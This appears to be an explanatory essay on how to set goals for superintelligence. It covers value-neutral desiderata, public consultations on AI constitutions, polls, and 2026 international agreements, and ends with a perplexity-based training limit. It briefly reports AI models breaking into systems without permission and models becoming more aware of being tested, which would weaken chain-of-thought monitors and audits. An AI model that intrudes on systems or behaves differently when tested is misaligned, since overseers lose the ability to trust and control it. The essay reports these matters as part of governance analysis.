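Suppose a person gives economic equality a weight of X today, and Y stands for the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. Under Y, the person should give equality a new weight, f_Y(X). In the simplest case, f_Y adds a fixed amount, so a socialist and a libertarian would still disagree about equality, but both would care about it more than before. The method is useful only if these changes in weight follow a pattern across ideologies, because otherwise f_Y would just list a separate answer for each one.

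A guaranteed income shows how economic growth might make it easier for people with different priorities to agree. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost about $304 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. If output grew to about $6 quadrillion, the same payment would take about 5 per cent of it. Someone who cared only slightly about poverty could then support the payment and still have plenty left for their other aims. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a rich world, whether people are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

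Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve desiderata (desirable features of policy) in this way. One is that everyone exposed to the risk should share in the benefits, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Two others are fast progress and safety. People with many different values have reason to want more of both, but the method doesn't determine which should take priority when they conflict. Bostrom and colleagues accept that how much it matters to get the benefits soon enough for people now alive depends on a person's values.

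### Three groups and five conditions

An invented example with three groups shows how far people with different goals can agree. Expanders want to fill the galaxy with happy lives. Conservers want people to leave nature alone, on Earth and beyond it. Contemporaries want to use all available resources to make life longer and richer for people alive today. No future could satisfy all three groups completely. Each group ranks five conditions adapted from MacAskill's list, with 1 as the most important.

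| Condition | Expanders | Conservers | Contemporaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low catastrophic risk | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Avoiding war | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Keeping options open | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Debate in which better arguments win | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rapid abundance | 5 | 5 | 1 |

All three groups would rather have each of these conditions than lack it, and all three rank low risk and avoiding war above better debate. For example, they could all support a treaty that made war less likely, and none would have to give up its vision.

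Suppose developers can launch superintelligence today with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, or wait 20 years and cut the chance to 1 per cent. If the launch goes well, superintelligence will end death from disease and ageing. For simplicity, assume that 60 million of today's eight billion people die each year before the launch, and that superintelligence would have saved them all.

Launching today means 800 million expected deaths. Waiting means that 1.2 billion people die before the launch, and a 1 per cent risk to the remaining 6.8 billion adds another 68 million, so the Contemporaries would launch. The Expanders would wait, since a 20-year delay matters little next to a better chance at a future lasting billions of years. The Conservers would also wait if the catastrophe threatened nature as well as people.

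The Contemporaries would change their minds if delay reduced the risk faster. They lose 60 million of eight billion people, or 0.75 per cent, in each year of delay, so they should accept another year if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In the example, the risk falls by only 0.45 points a year on average. If it started at 20 per cent and fell to 1 per cent over the same period, the average would be 0.95 points, and all three groups would wait. Whether the groups disagree therefore depends partly on a factual question, how quickly safety research works, and not only on their values.

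Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes up the Contemporaries' question with more elaborate models that include factors such as quality of life and progress in safety. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom replied that pushing AI forward in present circumstances is "abhorrent". Yet Bostrom's plan is to build the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This plan fits the 0.75-point rule if safety research moves fastest once there is a finished system to study.

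### How neutral is a waystation?

MacAskill does say which condition should take priority. He told 80,000 Hours that avoiding lock-in to a very bad future can matter more than getting AI's benefits quickly. The Expanders would agree, but the Contemporaries have no reason to unless the risk falls fast enough. This supports the objection that the list contains a hidden destination, or at least a hidden preference for very long, very large futures. Keeping options open also matters less to people who are sure they know the right way to live. MacAskill expects that some religious believers would refuse to reflect on their values for fear of losing their faith.

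MacAskill replies by offering alternative definitions for people who reject his way of adding up value, and by presenting viatopia as a framework, with a list that others can revise. Presenting it as a framework invites the opposite complaint, which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours put to him, that the idea is close to empty. MacAskill answered that it still rules some things out, such as building an AI to pursue one moral theory and handing it control.

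So the objection is partly right. The list is far more neutral than any utopia, and many people could agree to it, but some of them would reject a version precise enough to settle the hard trade-offs.

### What waiting costs

MacAskill's comparison between 10,000 years and a few minutes persuades only people who give great weight to future generations. The same is true of Ord's estimate that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. Neither argument addresses the objection of someone who will die during the wait.

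Ord's other, better reply is to delay only the most dangerous technologies while people develop narrower and safer tools. If those tools prevented half of all deaths, the Contemporaries would need each year of delay to cut the risk by only about 0.38 points. People would still die because of the delay, but how many depends on how much good AI can do without superintelligence.

Lukas Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, questions whether keeping options open is worth as much as its supporters think. Supporters argue that if humanity survives, wiser descendants can decide what to do and avoid creating suffering. Gloor argues that a future run by careful, compassionate people would probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. Most of the danger lies in futures where such people never gain control, and the options are of little use in those futures. He still thinks keeping options open has some value, so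 his argument only reduces how much we should give up for it.

### Who would run it, and who could end it?

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2021. He argued that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that add up over decades, and that stopping it for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war and would amount to world government. Ord considers this a straw man, because he would restrain only radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he proposed the bare minimum of binding international rules.

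Ord's reply deals with Hanson's broadest claim, but someone would still have to enforce even a short list of forbidden steps everywhere. *Long reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the idea, notes that reducing existential risk can conflict with keeping moral options open. Worldwide surveillance, for example, might stop a rogue laboratory but also crush dissent. Bostrom and colleagues want such measures to be available if catastrophe would otherwise follow, while MacAskill wants power widely spread. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to MacAskill's use of "we", arguing that if humanity could agree on where to go, it would have done so already. This objection has the weakest answer of all, because MacAskill's list describes a well-run society without saying who would create it.

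Hanson also warned that the waystation could become permanent because people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prevent that forever. Another of Forethought's readers suggested that society should remain a viatopia indefinitely, always ready to change course. That would be good if the society could still change, but the last item on MacAskill's list makes change harder, since arrangements that nobody can easily overturn are also hard to leave.

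A constitution for the waystation could reduce this danger by making its restrictions expire on a set date unless a new majority renews them. The rule would have to apply to the people enforcing the restrictions, who would have the most to lose from it.

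## The case for letting the public choose, and what consultations have found

MacAskill's list of conditions for a good waystation leaves open who should choose between them when they conflict. One answer is the public. People who will never agree on where AI should lead may still accept a decision they dislike if it came from a fair process, much as most voters accept the result when their candidate loses an election.

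The philosopher Iason Gabriel has applied this argument to AI. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), he thinks developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, using a process that gives no side an arbitrary advantage, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines.

In the strong version of this position, the public sets the goal and developers carry it out. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, as published by the Future of Life Institute, comes close to this with its principle that decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life "require democratic support". In the modest version, the public shapes the goal but someone else has the final say. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the premise that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone,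 yet the company decides which of the public's suggestions to adopt.

Supporters of both versions point out that a company sets a goal even when it consults nobody. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI, argues in *Democracy and AI* that without an alternative, "private defaults become global rules".

### Four ways to ask

An opinion poll is the simplest method of consulting the public. Pollsters ask a sample of people fixed questions and weight the answers so the sample resembles the population. A random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Polls are quick and cheap, but they record people's views before those people have thought about a question for long, and respondents can't raise a point that the pollster left out.

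Polis is an online voting tool in which participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can add their own for others to vote on. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides the map into opinion groups. Organisers can rank statements by "group-aware consensus", which is the product of every group's estimated rate of agreement with a statement.

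The score can rank a statement with strong support in every group above one that more people agree with overall. Suppose 99 per cent of a large group and 50 per cent of a group a quarter its size agree with a statement. Then 89 per cent of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.50. A statement that 85 per cent of each group supports scores 0.72.

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, adds discussion to an opinion poll. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in small moderated groups and question experts. The organisers then repeat the survey. The change in answers suggests how the wider public's views might change if people had time to study the question.

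In a citizens' assembly, fewer people consider the issues in more depth. Organisers choose members by lot, usually adjusting the draw to reflect the population. The members hear evidence, deliberate and write recommendations in their own words. In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens produced 20 proposals and that organisers also surveyed 734 residents. The proposals, which the centre outlines in *AI, good servant, bad master*, include a federal office for AI, support for retraining workers, and labels for human-made content.

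Some events called assemblies don't choose their members by lottery. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people. Such a meeting can produce good ideas, but its members attend because they have a stake in the subject, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what the public would decide.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

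In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to let members of the public write rules for an AI model. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a list of principles that it calls a constitution. During this training, a model compares possible answers and chooses the one that best fits a principle. Huang and colleagues used the same method but replaced the company's principles with the public's.

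The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, leaving out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants started with 21 example statements, submitted 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. After they removed duplicates, nonsense, and requests that training could not fulfil, the researchers had 275 statements left.

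The researchers then took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off score was 0.723. The software had found two opinion groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85 per cent in each to qualify. They then turned the statements into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

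About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more than half its principles encouraged good behaviour. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, by contrast, mostly lists things to prevent. People may find it easier to agree on what a chatbot should be like than on what a whole technology should achieve.

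Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which contained rules the public chose. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public model's answers to opinion questions were slightly further from the views of every US political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

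The experiment showed that a developer can turn public votes into a working model, but it gave weaker evidence that the model did what participants wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles. They also left the model to handle conflicts between principles. For instance, one principle favours answers that act as "humanity's helpers", and another discourages giving information that the model isn't confident about. The two would conflict if a sick person asked for a best guess.

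The public constitution had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, about respecting disability rights. Anthropic's staff wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. The company did not describe a comparable public vote.

### OpenAI's and Meta's consultations

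In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. By February 2025, according to the company, it was running its own pilot studies, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's main study followed in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

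The 80 per cent figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. Participants saw answers that OpenAI had chosen and never read the Model Spec. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings.

OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI acknowledged that it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had least influence over the most basic rules. Its reviewers also took into account dangers that participants had not considered, such as political persuasion targeted at huge numbers of people. These dangers were a sensible reason for caution, but OpenAI could have described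 them to the participants and asked again.

Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on "community forums", which use deliberative polling. In their October 2023 forum, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Participants broadly accepted human-like chatbots as long as users know they are talking to an AI.

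All three companies mainly asked how a chatbot should treat its users. Participants could help decide whether the chatbot should discuss a conspiracy theory, but the companies did not ask them whether to build superintelligence or what it would be for.

### Asking the world what it wants

The Collective Intelligence Project asks broader questions in its Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants used an AI-assisted tool to vote and explain their views. An even spread would put about 12 people from each country in each round, which is enough for a rough picture of world opinion but far too few to represent any one country.

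About 81 per cent of participants considered AI a valuable educational tool, but 87 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it. On work, 55 per cent expected AI to make good jobs harder to find and 28 per cent expected the opposite. Yet 53 per cent thought it would improve their community's wellbeing.

About 58 per cent of respondents also trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives could. This complicates the case for public choice, because if the second group became a majority, a fair vote could produce the handover to AI that the Pro-Human coalition wants to prevent. Anyone who would reject that result thinks some goals matter more than respecting a fair vote.

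According to *Anthropic Survey Finds 81% of Respondents Think AI is Creating Value* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes for AI. About a third wanted AI to give them more time, money or mental energy. About a quarter wanted better and more fulfilling work, and a fifth wanted help to learn, heal or grow. The respondents used Anthropic's Claude, so the survey provides little evidence about people who avoid AI.

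### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a one-day meeting of more than 650 "leaders & advocates". Despite its name, it was closer to a political convention than a citizens' assembly. Speakers included the senators Bernie Sanders and Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, several labour leaders, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears (Curi 2026, reporting for Axios). Some speakers hoped to make AI an issue in the November midterm elections.

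The speakers agreed more about the danger than about the response. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's leader, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted executive action at home and an end to China's access to American-made chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day. The meeting is good evidence that concern about AI crosses party lines among activists and politicians, but it isn't evidence of what the public thinks.

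### What an 80 to 10 result means

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, taken on 19 and 20 February 2026. In it, 80 per cent preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge of AI, and 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The institute calls this "a clear public mandate".

Respondents chose between two packages. Statement A combined human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights, and corporate accountability. Statement B combined fast progress, few heavy rules, safety through engineering and real-world testing, and letting markets decide what works. Someone who disliked one part of A would still choose it if B seemed worse overall. The institute's summary of A also mentions no drawbacks, such as later medical treatments or a smaller lead over China.

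The institute's figures show the effect of bundling. The institute also offered separate pairs of statements on four themes, and support for the pro-human side was 77 per cent on human control, 73 per cent on children and relationships, 72 per cent on liability and 69 per cent on preventing monopolies. Package A scored 80 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the pro-human side on monopolies, so at least 11 per cent of respondents chose the package without choosing that side.

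The sponsor also had a stake in the answer. Hardin used the poll to promote the declaration in the same announcement that described the institute's advertising campaign, worth up to $8 million. The sample is less of a problem. The stated margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size, which suggests that weighting left the poll about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. That is still easily enough to detect a 70-point gap.

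A plainer question produced a smaller majority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five per cent said "too little", 8 per cent said "too much", and 26 per cent chose the middle option, which the institute's pairs did not offer. Among Republicans, 53 per cent said "too little". The centre surveys a panel chosen by probability sampling (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and has no declaration to promote.

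Most respondents still favoured caution when poll questions mentioned its drawbacks. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 per cent wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. In a Fox News poll covered by Balara (2025), eight in ten voters favoured careful development over moving quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, also found that a majority supported stricter regulation when the question mentioned losing the lead.

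So most Americans do seem to prefer caution, and that result isn't just an effect of how one poll framed its question. But the Axios Harris question is also slanted, since few people are against getting things right. It also didn't say how long the delay would be. A respondent might accept six months but not 20 years, or might change their mind if the breakthrough was a treatment for their own illness. Many Americans may also think they have little to lose by waiting. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 per cent expected more good.

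A conjoint experiment can measure such trade-offs better. Researchers ask people to choose between pairs of policies whose features vary at random, then estimate from many choices how much each feature matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one that ran in seven countries, including China, India and the United States, in December 2025. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and the paper concludes that current governance often doesn't match public preferences. A similar experiment could vary how long a delay lasts and how much risk it removes.

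### How much people agree on ends

These studies found wide agreement on the conditions for developing AI. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 85 per cent agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems, and 69 per cent would ban superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Participants in the 2023 Polis vote also mostly agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, where everyone votes the same way, to 1, where the votes split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, which is a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody passed.

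People agree less about who should be in charge. Balara found voters divided over who should regulate AI. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 54 per cent wanted the US government to write rules for AI companies and 53 per cent wanted companies to write shared rules together, so respondents could evidently choose both. The share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks also differs between countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

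There is much less evidence about ends. The hopes in Anthropic's survey are varied but mostly compatible, since one person's free time doesn't stop another from finding better work. People are more likely to clash over how to share the wealth AI creates, or whether they should still need to work. Consultations have only begun to address these questions. The Collective Intelligence Project took up how to share the wealth in its eighth Global Dialogue, which it describes in *Built on Shared Knowledge*.

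### When a majority contradicts itself

Even if organisers asked about ends directly, the majority's answers might be inconsistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three voters are deciding whether their country should loosen its AI safety rules. Each first answers whether the country should keep its lead in AI and whether keeping it requires looser rules. They agree that the country should loosen the rules only if the answer to both questions is yes.

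| | Should we keep our lead? | Does keeping it require looser rules? | Should we loosen the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each voter's views are consistent. Ben wants the country to keep its lead but thinks it can do so without looser rules, and Chloe thinks keeping the lead would require looser rules but doesn't want the lead. But there is a majority for keeping the lead, a majority who believe this requires looser rules, and a majority against loosening them, so a government could not follow all three results.

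Something like this could be happening in real polls. In the Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent held both views. These people aren't contradicting themselves if they think the country can have both, but Gallup's published results don't show whether they think so.

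Organisers can avoid the contradiction by counting votes on the two questions and deducing the policy, or by counting only votes on the policy. In the example, the first method loosens the rules and the second keeps them, so the choice of method decides the outcome. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting method will sometimes give inconsistent or incomplete answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual views and treats all voters and all questions alike.

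Discussion may help in practice. If Ben persuaded Ana that the country could stay ahead without looser rules, the majority's views would become consistent. This is a good reason to prefer deliberation to a quick poll when questions are linked, though longer discussion may not lead to agreement.

### Agendas, samples and sponsors

The discursive dilemma strengthens an older objection to consultations, that organisers control the result by controlling the agenda. From April to June 2026, the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia held a citizens' assembly on how digital progress and AI could support a self-determined life in old age. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026), the assembly proposed a chatbot for questions about long-term care. The chatbot may be a good idea, but the assembly's question already assumed that AI would help. Campaigners also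 frame questions. Before the New Orleans meeting that ratified the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the institute wrote a preamble, published in *Keep The Future Human* (2026), that called the industry's path a "race to replace" humanity.

Letting participants add to the agenda partly solves this problem. In the Polis vote, the public's statements far outnumbered the 21 examples, and Huang and colleagues published the anonymised data so that others could check their choices. But they excluded statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on a constitution could not make the model do it. Participants could make proposals only within the project's scope. An assembly could avoid this limit by letting members chosen by lot write its question.

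Most consultations also leave out most of the world. The 2023 constitution drew only on Americans, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Wider surveys are possible. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries in 36 languages, and it puts those countries' combined share of the world's population at 63 per cent. Organisers who reach more people still have to decide how to count them. India and China together would have more than a third of the votes if each person had one, but about 1 per cent if each country had one.

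A better sample doesn't protect minorities either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the public constitution involved a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus softens this, but only for minorities that the software recognises as a group. If a religious minority made up a tenth of each of the two opinion groups, a statement that all its members rejected and everyone else supported would still score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and enter the constitution.

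The most serious objection is that sponsors can ignore the results. Anthropic trained a chatbot on rules produced by participants' votes, as it had told them it would, but the chatbot was a research model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control, but its own staff decide which feedback counts. Assemblies run by public bodies often have no more power. Members of North Rhine-Westphalia's assembly gave their recommendations to the president of the state parliament, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents its report as a "compass" for policymakers.

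Companies can reply that they know about risks the public hasn't studied and remain legally responsible for their products. This justifies keeping a veto over particular rules, but not using it without explanation. A company could promise to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for each refusal, which would be a small burden.

Governments can go further and make the public's decision binding. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on amending the constitution, so citizens could put the assembly's proposals on the ballot without parliament's approval. The result would apply only in Switzerland, where none of the leading AI companies has its headquarters.

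## The case for agreeing on limits instead of ends

A vote in Switzerland cannot bind a company in California or Beijing. A goal that covers every leading developer needs an agreement among governments and companies, which want different things from AI. Supporters of limits think such an agreement is possible if it doesn't specify ends. People who disagree about the best future can still agree not to risk some of the worst ones, and they can set conditions that developers must meet before building more powerful systems.

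Rivals have made agreements like this before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two superpowers wanted opposite futures, but neither wanted more radioactive fallout. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to check for them.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence applies similar reasoning to AI. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Signatories didn't have to say what they would do with superintelligence once those conditions held, or whether they wanted it at all. Someone who thinks machines should never rival people could sign alongside someone who hopes superintelligence will end ageing, because both want a ban for now.

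The statement is more specific than most goals for AI, since it names an activity and two conditions for allowing it. But it gives no figure for either condition, whereas the organisers at Asilomar required 90 per cent agreement among the scientists there. If 70 per cent of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe, signatories could disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. The statement also leaves open who would declare the conditions met.

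### Three agreements from autumn 2026

Governments and companies drew up their own texts in autumn 2026, after AI models had broken into systems that nobody had asked them to enter. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he and 21 other leaders had signed. Eight days later President Trump and six companies signed a short pact at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), while Mascellino (2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of a third text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

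| | Call for Control | Joint Commitment | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated purpose of AI** | It could "improve lives, advance science and strengthen our economies" | None in the terms that reporters described | AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" |
| **Duties for companies** | Publish safety protocols, test models before release, give independent evaluators enough access | Run internal controls, check them with an internal team and an outside auditor, report to an independent board committee | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, be able to shut models down |
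| **Duties for governments** | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, explore an international institution | None | Clarify liability for large-scale damage, protect whistleblowers, share warnings |
| **Signatories** | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Nine states, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
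| **Notable absentees** | United States, China, UK, France, all companies | Microsoft, Chinese developers, all other governments | United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI |
| **Enforcement** | None | None, though Trump called it "morally binding" | No penalties of its own, but it refers to oversight by national authorities |

Accounts of the Paris signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. He or she leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. On either count, the United States and China signed neither international text, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris talks. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the White House pact and the Paris Declaration.

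Under each text, developers should test their models and let outsiders check the results. The White House pact is the most detailed about how a company should organise this. Its internal controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether a model is hacking systems without permission. The Paris Declaration covers more of what happens before release, since its shutdown duty applies to training and internal use as well as released products.

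But none of the three sets a limit that developers agree not to cross. The Call for Control comes closest. Its signatories want to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they name no threshold, and crossing one would lead only to a meeting. The Paris signatories promise to be able to shut a model down, but don't say when they would have to. Stanciuc notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

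Even supporters of the White House pact disagree about how much it settles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The pact allows that laws might eventually follow. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pact in many ways as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

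### How little the texts say about purpose

The Call for Control gives AI's benefits one short sentence before turning to its risks. The Paris signatories say a little more, calling AI an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress. A government that wants machines to do most human work could accept both descriptions, and so could one that wants to protect every job. Both descriptions fail all five questions to ask of a goal, as does "AI should benefit all of humanity".

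The Call for Control does contain one claim about how to share AI's benefits. Its signatories, who include the presidents of Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, want stronger oversight that doesn't make access to them more unequal between countries. A country determined to stay ahead would find that hard to accept, although the United States may have had other reasons for not signing.

The leaders also declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This appears to forbid the future wanted by the Anthropic employees who told Axios that humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. A limit can therefore rule out a future that some people want, even if it sounds like a safety rule anyone could support.

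### A stopping point measured by perplexity

The developers' proposals of November 2026 come closer to setting an actual limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If that is right, labs can track general progress by measuring how well their models predict text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that he prefers perplexity to standard benchmarks because benchmarks are open to interpretation and labs can game them.

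A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next one. Testers look at the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ that it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, and calculate:

> perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, and the cube root of 0.1 is about 0.46. The perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the score, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 0.77 here. Lower is better for both measures.

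OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the score for GPT-3.5 and the score at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026) gives the score for GPT-4. The other columns are calculated from the first, assuming natural logarithms.

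| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models begin solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Only about ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that can do original mathematics. Pachocki admits he doesn't know what the next capabilities will be. He also expects the main methods of auditing models to become less effective at that level, and models to become more aware of being tested.

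His plan, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, has four parts:

1. Developers agree on how to evaluate these models and challenge the arguments for their safety by the time anyone first uses them.
2. They set a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements".
3. They name a concrete achievement in understanding and monitoring AI that must come before anyone crosses the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.
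4. Once they have reached it, they set the next limit in the same way.

They would have to agree quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). At the faster rate, developers would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the older rate. The faster rate is a shaky basis for a forecast because it rests on less than a year of data, but models could pass the limit before negotiators relying on the slower rate had agreed on it.

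### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief scientific officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and supported the search for a common measure, but he doubted that perplexity alone would be enough.

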